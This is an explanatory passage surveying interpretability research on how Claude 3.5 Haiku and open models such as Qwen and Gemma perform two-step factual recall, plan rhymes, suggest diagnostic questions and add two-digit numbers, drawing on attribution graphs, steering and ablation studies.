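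Other models reach the right answer without a bridge. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) discusses work by Ju and colleagues (2024) on knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact stored in a model. Edits often failed to carry over to two-step questions because of "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. If Haiku were edited to give Houston as the capital of Texas, the link from Dallas would still favour Austin. The survey also reports that removing shortcuts reduces performance by nearly a factor of three, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory.

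That conclusion doesn't follow for the Dallas prompt, where the swaps show that the intermediate step affects the answer. But Dallas and Austin presumably appear together in a great deal of text, so a model would be expected to have a shortcut for this question, and a test designed to exclude shortcuts would probably leave it out. The Dallas graph therefore can't show whether Haiku would do as well with two entities it had rarely seen together. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links a model's ability to combine facts to what it saw in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

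*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* cites more favourable evidence from Yang and colleagues (2025), whose experiments consistently found signs of step-by-step processing in the tasks they studied. These findings are compatible with the failures, since a model may combine some facts in steps, recall others directly and sometimes do both at once, as on the Dallas prompt.

### From one prompt to a hundred

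Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and limit their claims to the examples they traced. The Dallas experiments show that Haiku does not rely only on memorised answers to two-step questions. They can't show how often it uses an intermediate step, since one example is compatible with almost any frequency above zero.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced 100 questions of this kind about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate place, or bridge, and half with a country. An automated pipeline grouped the features and found a group for the bridge in 97 of the pruned graphs. People checked the other three and found bridge features in two of them, bringing the total to 99.

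Doubling the bridge group's activation made the correct answer more likely, and setting the activation to zero made that answer less likely. This held for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong. At least some of the errors may therefore occur because the bridge is too weak rather than missing.

This is much better evidence that the intermediate step is common, at least for capitals. But it doesn't measure how much shortcuts contribute, because a model can have both an active bridge group and a direct link. All 100 questions are also about capitals, and the locations and capitals of states and countries are probably among the most common facts in a model's training data. The results may not hold for less common relations, such as the birthplace of a novel's translator.

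## Single-prompt tracing: rhyming poems and medical diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a rhyming couplet and making a medical diagnosis. Many of the poem's features are specific to a word or a sound, but the experiments suggest that the model uses them in a general procedure. In the medical graphs, it is hard to find any general step beyond the links between particular conditions and their symptoms. One might expect roughly the reverse, because a couplet's line has to end on a particular word, while a diagnosis seems to need something more general, such as a way of comparing the possible causes of a set of symptoms.

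### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and then finding a word that fits and rhymes, or it could plan, choosing a candidate ending first and writing towards it. The researchers expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word.

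Instead, they found that important parts of the graph were on the new-line token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhyming with sounds like "it" and "eet". Those activate "rabbit" and "habit" features on the new-line token. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate "say 'rabbit'" features, which promote the final word. The full graph also has groups of features that promote parts of a word, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

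In a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, the same "rabbit" features activate comparison features, which fire before phrases such as "like a". The planned ending therefore also affects the words that lead up to it.

The comparison features are probably the most generic of these groups, since they could contribute to any simile in verse or prose. The rhyme features could contribute to any line that ends in the same sound, though the graph doesn't show whether the model also uses them outside poetry. The "say rabbit" group resembles "say Austin" in the graph for the capital of Texas, because each always promotes one particular word.

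The "rabbit" features on the new-line token are harder to classify. They would be extremely bespoke if Haiku used them only to plan rhymes, but they probably also fire in other contexts, such as an article about pets. An equivalent feature from another poem, for "green", fires on the word in many contexts, including misspellings. If the "rabbit" features are similar, they are selective but have several uses, like the "Texas" features. This evidence comes only from testing where a feature fires.

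### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the rest changed to fit. One result was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

To find out where the plan has its effect, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the new-line token, the only place where the planning features are normally active. This makes it less likely that a strong "green" feature pushes the model towards saying "green" regardless of where it is activated.

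They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without an injection, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the later steps can use a planned word even when it doesn't rhyme. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word.

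The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan someone gives it. It is less clear how often Haiku makes its own plans, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The words "rabbit" and "green" are also easy to work into a poem, and a word such as "nevertheless" would be a harder test.

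### A procedure and its contents

The experiments suggest that Haiku can represent a candidate word on the new-line token, use it to choose the words leading up to the ending, and then produce it. This procedure may be general even if the contents it works on, such as "rabbit", "habit" and "green", are specific.

Counting generic features could easily miss the structure that graphs of different poems share. Ten couplets with ten different endings would produce ten graphs with different planned-word groups, and each group would look bespoke because it appeared in only one graph. But the groups would all be on the new-line token and have similar connections, so the graphs would share the arrangement of their nodes more than the nodes themselves.

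However, like the swaps of Texas for California, the injections can't rule out separate connections for each word. One way to investigate this is to find the parts of a model that carry the planned word or rhyme to later positions, and check whether the same parts carry different words. Researchers have done this in openly available models, although not all of those models plan the way Haiku does.

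### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They require a model to have an internal representation of a word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at a later position, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word.

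Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and that removing this representation stops it from later saying "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital. Being able to read a future word from a model's activations meets neither condition by itself, since the model might not use that information.

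Hanna and Ameisen's main test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to output "accountant" first has to output "an". They wrote 458 prompts like this about professions and objects, most of which required "a". All the models did well on the "a" prompts, but only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" prompts right. The two smallest always output "a".

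Hanna and Ameisen then used per-layer transcoders to make a graph for each prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features for saying "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. On prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planned-word features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect on the "a" prompts, presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

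To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so much of the effect depends on intermediate features.

The planned-word features carried only a small share of the influence in these graphs, even when the model correctly output "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest goes through features that detect that an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an". If so, the generic features account for more of the influence, while the more specific ones determine which of the two words the model outputs. The "say a capital" and "Texas" features play similar generic and specific roles.

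### Is the mechanism the same for every task?

Hanna and Ameisen ran similar experiments on other tasks. In one, the model had to say how many animals were left after some had gone, choosing "is" before "1" and "are" before a larger number. Another used the Spanish articles "el" and "la". A third used Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun and depend on the noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread".

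| Task | Planned-word features | Features for the earlier word | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Present | Present | Clear on "an" prompts |
| "is" or "are" | Mainly for small numbers, especially 1 | Present for "is" | Clear on "is" prompts |
| "el" or "la" | Few, often for the English word | Not reported | Little effect |
| Chinese measure words | Present | Only for some measure words | New measure word in up to 52% of swaps |

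Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models don't use one circuit for all planning tasks. Successful cases often follow the same pattern, in which features for a planned word activate features for the word before it, but the models seem to learn that pattern separately for each task. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model always chose "is" when it should have, but was much less reliable on "an". They suggest that models first learn to plan in cases that are common in the training text and where planning most reduces their errors.

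The gaps in the table could partly come from the transcoders' feature dictionary. On the Chinese prompts, the researchers often found no feature for the particular measure word. But interventions were about twice as effective when later parts of the model could change in response as when those parts were held fixed, so the model seems to have intermediate steps that the transcoders missed. There were also only ten Chinese prompts.

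The evidence against a single shared circuit is fairly good, but it doesn't make each circuit bespoke. The circuit for choosing between "a" and "an" is specific to one kind of grammatical choice, but it can work for "accountant", "octopus" and any other noun the model has learned.

### How the Qwen models rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines of couplets and asked each model to write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then made attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

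In the larger models, most of these graphs look more like improvisation than Haiku's does. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end, "near end of line" features make it attend to the end of the first line, from which it copies features for the rhyme. These copied features promote a rhyming word, and "end of line" features then end the line. When the researchers strengthened the "near end of line" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. Sometimes a model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

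Each rhyme feature often represents only part of a rhyme. For "stayed" and "laid", the models use one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". The "d" feature could also help with "bed" or "road", so these features are presumably more reusable than Haiku's "rabbit" features. A model that plans a whole word in advance may therefore have a graph that looks more bespoke than the graph of a model that improvises.

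To test for planning, the researchers reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But they didn't seem to choose the words leading up to the rhyme to prepare for it. While the intervention stayed on, the models were about equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether the words before it came from their original second line or from the one they had written under the intervention.

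In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active slightly early, such as a "say 'night'" feature before "in the night". Strengthening features like this while the models continued fragments of children's stories often made them produce the word, but even the largest model used it coherently, in a context adapted to the word, in only about 10% of cases.

### Planning without transcoders

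In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged a model's activations at the end of the first line over many examples. They then steered the model from one rhyme to another by taking the difference between the two averages as a direction and adding it to the activations at one token.

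Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, although less reliably in some of the models that were weakest at rhyming. In one case, Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing" without steering, and with "bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

To test whether the second line prepares for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

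The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the new rhyme active while they compared the two contexts, so the injected features may have hidden a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the wording as the only source of the rhyme, so their test is probably more sensitive to weak backward planning. It doesn't show that the models select a specific word in advance, as Haiku seems to, because any word in the rhyme family counts as a success.

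Both teams found that planning gets stronger in larger models. But Haiku's planning on the new-line token seems unusual. Maar and colleagues found that steering at that token had a pronounced effect in only two of the models they studied, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that many models have information about the coming rhyme on the new-line token, but that only Gemma 3 27B uses it. When they replaced the activations there with ones from a line that had a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, while the rest of their Qwen, Gemma and Llama models were almost unaffected. Those models draw the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, which fits the circuit Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen.

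*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B completed the original carrot prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and that suppressing its "habit" features didn't change the earlier words in the line. A model can therefore rhyme the same line well without any sign of Haiku's procedure.

### The parts that carry the rhyme

The best evidence for a general procedure comes from the attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between positions. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found that five heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the new-line token. Changing only the output of these heads made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at that token. Changing the MLP layers most likely to be involved had no effect. The same five heads worked across the five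 rhyme pairs tested. With so few pairs, the estimate is imprecise, and other rhymes might depend on other heads.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. Across four couplets with various rhymes, changing these heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. The same heads could therefore carry "-ight", "-ain" and "-ick". The MLPs in later layers then turned the rhyme into predictions of specific words.

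These heads contributed little when the model had to choose "a" or "an" before answering a question. A different head seemed to matter most in that task. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism because they found signs of it in all 23 models and in both tasks. But they conclude that rhyming and question answering use distinct circuits with a similar structure. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's answer. The procedure for rhyming seems general across rhymes but not across tasks.

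In an attribution graph, attention appears only in the edges. If Haiku also relies on a few heads to carry planned words, the most reusable part of its rhyming procedure has no node in the graph. A share computed from the nodes would count "rabbit" but not any heads that carry it.

### From pregnancy to preeclampsia

For the medical case, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They prompted Haiku to name one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

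The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the graph has a group of features for it. Some fire most strongly on the word "preeclampsia", some on discussions of its symptoms, and others on almost any text about the condition. The strongest inputs to this group are by far the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. The other symptoms in the prompt contribute less. The group then activates features for further symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers. A group for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, such as gallbladder inflammation, is also active.

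None of the feature groups looks specific to this patient. The features for pregnancy, headache and blood pressure could contribute to many medical questions and to non-medical text. "Preeclampsia" is comparable to "Texas" because it concerns one subject but could help answer different questions about it, such as its treatment, causes or risks. The features for visual problems could presumably also receive input from features for migraine or diabetes.

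Suppressing the "preeclampsia" group reduced the activity of the features for its symptoms. Haiku's most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders, whose features were already active as an alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the original answer, "visual disturbances", depends on the intermediate diagnosis and not only on direct links from the words of the prompt.

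*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets this graph as a sign of something like understanding, because the connections between the features mirror those between the disease and its symptoms, and because rival diagnoses are active together, as they would be in a doctor's mind. It argues that this can justify only "local" trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. A single tested prompt may not justify even that much trust. Two diagnoses can also be active at once without the model comparing them.

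### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for three other patients but did not report interventions for those cases. All four cases are simple, and the researchers note that real diagnosis is often much more ambiguous.

| Patient | Active conditions | Reported inputs to them | Question asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, with high blood pressure and abdominal pain | Preeclampsia; gallbladder and bile duct disorders | Mainly pregnancy, then blood pressure (for preeclampsia) | Visual disturbances |
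| Sudden severe headache at the gym | Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain); meningitis symptoms | Headache | Neck stiffness |
| Headache, fever, confusion and a stiff neck | Meningitis | Neck stiffness and pain | Rash |
| Fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Heart failure; acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) | Swelling and breathlessness (for heart failure) | Chest pain |

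In each case, features for the patient's symptoms activate features for one or more conditions, which promote another symptom. The repeated pattern could be a general diagnostic procedure, but it could equally be learned associations that happen to have the same form. Medical texts often mention meningitis with a rash and heart disease with chest pain, so a model could learn each link separately.

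Features for meningitis or its symptoms appear in two of the graphs, which is a small piece of evidence about reuse. In the stiff neck case, they lead to a question about a rash. In the sudden headache case, they receive input from the features for headache and for bleeding around the brain, even though meningitis isn't a particularly likely diagnosis. This looks more like one idea activating a related one than a step that selects plausible diagnoses.

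A few groups of features are broader than a single disease. Features for general neurological symptoms contribute to "neck", and those for general cardiovascular symptoms contribute to "chest". These features could be used across a whole branch of medicine, but they still represent a subject rather than a way of reasoning about it.

### Looking for a diagnostic step

A doctor who can ask only one question should ask about a symptom that helps distinguish the possible conditions. A general diagnostic step would have to compare the conditions in this way, whatever they were. Simple association would instead pick out the symptom most strongly linked to the active conditions.

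The difference can be put in a formula. Let $c_i$ be the activation of condition $i$, and $w_{is}$ the strength of its link to symptom $s$. Association gives each symptom the score

$$\sum_i c_i \, w_{is}$$

whereas a simple comparison of two conditions would use the difference between their links, $|w_{1s} - w_{2s}|$.

Suppose preeclampsia has an activation of 3 and gallbladder disease has an activation of 1 (the numbers in this example are invented). Visual disturbances have a link of 5 to preeclampsia and 0 to gallbladder disease, and vomiting has a link of 3 to both. The association method multiplies each link by the activation of its diagnosis and adds the results, so visual disturbances score 15 and vomiting scores 12. The comparison method subtracts a symptom's link to gallbladder disease from its link to preeclampsia, which gives scores of 5 and 0. Both methods choose visual disturbances,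 so we can't tell from Haiku's answer which one it uses.

The published intervention doesn't settle this either. If the model works by association, suppressing preeclampsia leaves only the links from the gallbladder disorders, which would explain why Haiku switched to one of their symptoms. Suppressing the gallbladder features would be more informative. Under association, the score for vomiting would fall from 12 to 9 and visual disturbances would stay at 15, so their lead would grow. If the model were instead comparing the two conditions, suppressing one would remove the main reason to prefer visual disturbances, and their lead should shrink.

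The patient with swollen ankles comes closest to showing a comparison. Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to distinguish acute coronary syndrome from heart failure, because acute coronary syndrome is more likely to cause sudden, severe pain. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether Haiku takes this into account. The features for acute coronary syndrome get only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, so it isn't clear why they are active. Haiku may also favour the question because acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. Its written answer gives a similar rationale, but the researchers warn that a model's stated reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside it.

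They conclude that Haiku's reasoning in such cases often includes logical steps but also seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. The diagrams have no "compare the diagnoses" group, but this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't compare them. The diagrams may omit a general comparison step, or the step may depend on attention, as much of the rhyming procedure does in the Gemma models.

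Some models do have features for general diagnostic ideas. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 models processing medical text. Sparse autoencoders extract features from activations, much as transcoders do. One feature responds to text about the specificity of diagnostic tests, such as a sentence saying that a test produces few false positives. But a feature that fires on text about specificity may not help the model choose a good test or question.

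Swapping conditions would test more directly for a general step. Researchers could inject "meningitis" features into the preeclampsia prompt and see whether Haiku asks about a rash. If it did, and many other conditions worked equally well, then the step from a diagnosis to a question would at least accept different diagnoses, as the new-line token in the poems accepts different planned words. To test whether the step also compares diagnoses, researchers could inject two conditions at once and see whether the model avoids asking about symptoms they share.

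## Testing every input in a domain: two-digit addition

Researchers can't run a model on every possible question about Texas or about a patient with a headache, so they have to judge a feature's other uses from samples. Two-digit addition is small enough to test completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 (100 × 100) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, with prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", and it answered every one correctly.

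For each feature, they recorded its activation on the equals sign in all 10,000 sums and plotted the results on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The plot shows exactly which of these sums activate the feature. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already drawn such plots for individual neurons.

The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. A condition on the last digits appears as a regular grid of points, and a condition on approximate size appears as a band or a patch. A feature for the memorised sum 36 + 59 alone would appear as a single point, or as two if it also fired on 59 + 36.

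The table shows how many of the 10,000 pairs would activate each feature if its label described it exactly. An underscore stands for any digits.

| Feature | Pattern | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Either number ends in 9 | Evenly spaced rows and columns | 1,900 |
| Sum ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten apart | 1,000 |
| "_6 + _9", in either order | Grid of points | 200 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Two diagonal lines | 100 |
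| 36 + 59 only | One or two points | 1 or 2 |

Even a feature for sums ending in 95, which fires on 1% of the pairs, would help with a hundred different problems.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. On the last-digit path, features that detect the final 6 and the final 9 activate features for adding numbers with those endings. These activate the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums that end in 5.

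On the least precise size path, features for each number's rough size activate features such as "add something near 57". These feed a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of moderate precision. The paths then meet in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output.

None of these paths could determine the answer alone. A last digit of 5 leaves twenty possible sums, from 5 to 195, and being within about five of 92 leaves roughly the numbers from 87 to 97. Only 95 satisfies both conditions. In the method taught in schools, one adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5 and carries the 1 into the tens column. Here the size paths supply the tens digit instead, so they have to be accurate enough to distinguish 95 from 85.

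When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. Haiku's explanation is therefore a poor guide to how it adds. The experiment also shows that the same features work when the question is in ordinary language.

### Suppressing each path

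To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activation:

| Group reversed | Effect inside the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final 6 of 36 | Last-digit path suppressed, size paths mostly intact | 98 |
| Final 9 of 59 | Last-digit path suppressed, size paths mostly intact | 91 |
| Rough size of either number | Low-precision path suppressed, last-digit path intact | Not reported |
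| "_6 + _9" | Not reported separately | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Not reported separately | Spread over a wider band |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 would make sense if the model, without the 6, added the 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a final 8. Removing the 9 should then make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

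The better evidence is that both wrong answers are in the nineties. Changing the last-digit path changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as expected if the paths are largely separate. But the label "near 92" is clearly approximate, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92 than 98 is. The model must be getting a better estimate of the sum's size from other features.

Reversing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98 confidently, whereas reversing the "_6 + _9" lookup feature made its answer vague. One possible reason is that another lookup feature, such as "_9 + _9", can take over in the first case, while nothing is left to determine the last digit in the second. The published experiments don't test this explanation.

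### Why the model needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature can't compute directly from two numbers whether their sum ends in 5. Such a feature would be much more generic than separate features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both end in 5.

A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total, called its pre-activation, exceeds a threshold. If only the two numbers change between prompts, and attention and normalisation stay the same, the pre-activation for $x + y$ is

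$$p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

where $u(x)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(y)$ is the contribution of the second and $c$ is everything else. Now take two sums that equal 5 and swap their second numbers:

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

Suppose the threshold is 1, and the feature reaches 2 on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then 4, so at least one term on the right must be 2 or more. The feature must therefore fire on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

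A feature for just 1 + 4 avoids this difficulty. If a first number of 1 contributes 1, a second number of 4 contributes 1, every other number contributes 0 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present. A later feature can then respond to any sum of 5 by adding up the outputs of the lookup features for 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and so on, and firing whenever any of them does.

The constraint also applies to the "_6 + _9" feature, which fires on the two endings in either order. If it took its input directly from the numbers and fired on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, it would also have to fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. So a feature that fires on both orders but not on the doubles needs an earlier step. The features for adding a number ending in 9 come before "_6 + _9" in the graph and may be part of that step.

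A model could find the last digit of any sum with 55 lookup features, one for each pair of final digits (ignoring order), and ten more for the last digit of the result. Memorising every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 5,050 features, again ignoring order. Finding a narrow feature such as "_6 + _9" in a graph is therefore not evidence that the model has memorised 36 + 59.

The architecture requires an intermediate step, but the step doesn't have to be this narrow. One feature could fire on every sum of at least 5 and another on every sum of at least 6. Both obey the constraint. A later feature could then fire only on sums of exactly 5 if the first feature excited it and the second suppressed it more strongly. The use of one feature per pair of digits must therefore come either from how the model learned to add or from the CLT, whose training favours having few features active at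 once.

The argument also applies more strictly to CLT features than to the neurons of some models. Llama models, for instance, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities and so is not limited to thresholding a sum.

### The same feature outside arithmetic prompts

The "_6 + _9" feature also fires in an astronomical table, a table of costs and a journal reference, none of which contains an explicit sum, so it is not just part of a routine for solving written sums. If it were, it would be generic among sums but bespoke among tasks in general.

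In the table of costs, the feature fires where the cost rises from $26,880 to $35,820. The increase is just under $9,000, so in thousands of dollars the model has to add about 9 to 26 to get 35. This suggests that the feature can work on part of a number, and that one of the quantities being added can be one the model has to infer from earlier rows.

The journal reference, in which the model dates volume 36 of *Polymer* to 1995, shows how the feature connects to knowledge of a particular subject. Anthropic's researchers recognised five features in the graph from their graphs of plain sums. Two other groups of features represent when the journal was founded, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. These groups replace the second number in a written sum. The first gives its approximate size, and the second helps fix its last digit.

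Like the swap that changed 1995 to 1998, suppressing the lookup feature changed the prediction. The feature's direct effect on the output was weak, but its indirect effect through the features for the sum was strong enough to cause the change, so the later steps of the addition path seem to work here as well.

These tests are good evidence that the model causally reuses the feature in the journal reference, but for the two tables they show only that the feature fires where it would be useful. They also don't explain how the model recognises that it should add, or what it should add. It could do this quite differently for journals, measurements and accounts, so a generic adding step may depend on bespoke steps that prepare its inputs.

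The model can also use the result of an addition in a longer calculation, as in the earlier example of "(4 + 5) * 3". In that example, features that represent the type of expression push the model towards treating the 9 as an intermediate result. The adding features can therefore stay the same whether or not the sum is the final answer, while features for the context determine how the model uses the sum.

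### Connections that hold for every prompt

A graph for one sum can't show which other lookup features lead to "the sum ends in 5", because they aren't active. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature connects to another regardless of the prompt. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$, the virtual weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

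The sum includes what $s$ writes to every layer before $t$ reads the residual stream, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Multiplying the virtual weight by the activation of $s$ gives the part of an attribution graph edge that doesn't pass through attention.

Many of these weights have no effect because they connect features that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and it arises because millions of features share the same residual stream. In 18L, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

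One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The abbreviation stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution", and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. If a connection has a virtual weight of 10 but its two features never fire together, the fraction and the adjusted weight are both 0. If another connection has a virtual weight of 0.5 but its source has an average activation of 4 when the target fires, its adjusted weight is 2.

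For the game feature, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it can make a tiny weight look important if two features often fire together. It also misses suppression, because a feature that always prevents another from firing never fires at the same time as that other feature.

Addition allows a simpler remedy. The researchers excluded features unrelated to addition by keeping only those that fire on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. The published map for 18L has 2,931 of the dictionary's 10 million features. Most of the remaining connections make sense when one compares the two features' plots. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs of digits.

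This map gives a better picture of reuse than a single graph. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 can feed lookup features that pair 9 with any other final digit, and a feature for sums ending in 5 can receive input from lookup features for five pairs (0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8). The lookup features are the narrowest part of the last-digit path because each covers a single pair, while the features before and after them are more generic.

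However, the cut-off of 10 sums would exclude from the map any feature specific to a memorised sum, such as one that fired only on 36 + 59 and 59 + 36. The map therefore shows that a shared method exists, but it does not rule out that the model has also memorised some answers, perhaps those to common sums such as 50 + 50.

### Heuristics or rotations?

Researchers disagree about what kind of method this is. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, describe it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. In Llama3-8B, the arithmetic depended on about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers. One such neuron fires when the answer is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to the size of one operand, or to whether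 it is even. Together, these rules make 158 the most likely answer, although none of them singles it out.

An automated test matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the sums that activated the neuron most and the sums that fit the rule, so many matches may be loose. Removing all the neurons matched to one type of rule reduced accuracy on the problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer.

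Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise individual sums nor follow a robust algorithm. They found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so more than half of the neurons that matter for addition also matter for subtraction, multiplication or division, though not necessarily through the same rule.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles:

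$$\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A number's position on a circle with period $T$ repeats every $T$ numbers, so the circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit. Combining a straight line with a circle gives a helix. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock.

On the circle for the last digit, each step is 36°. The number 36 is at 6 × 36° = 216°, and 59 is at 9 × 36° = 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 5. On the circle with 100 positions, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The procedure is the same for every pair of numbers, with no separate step for 6 + 9.

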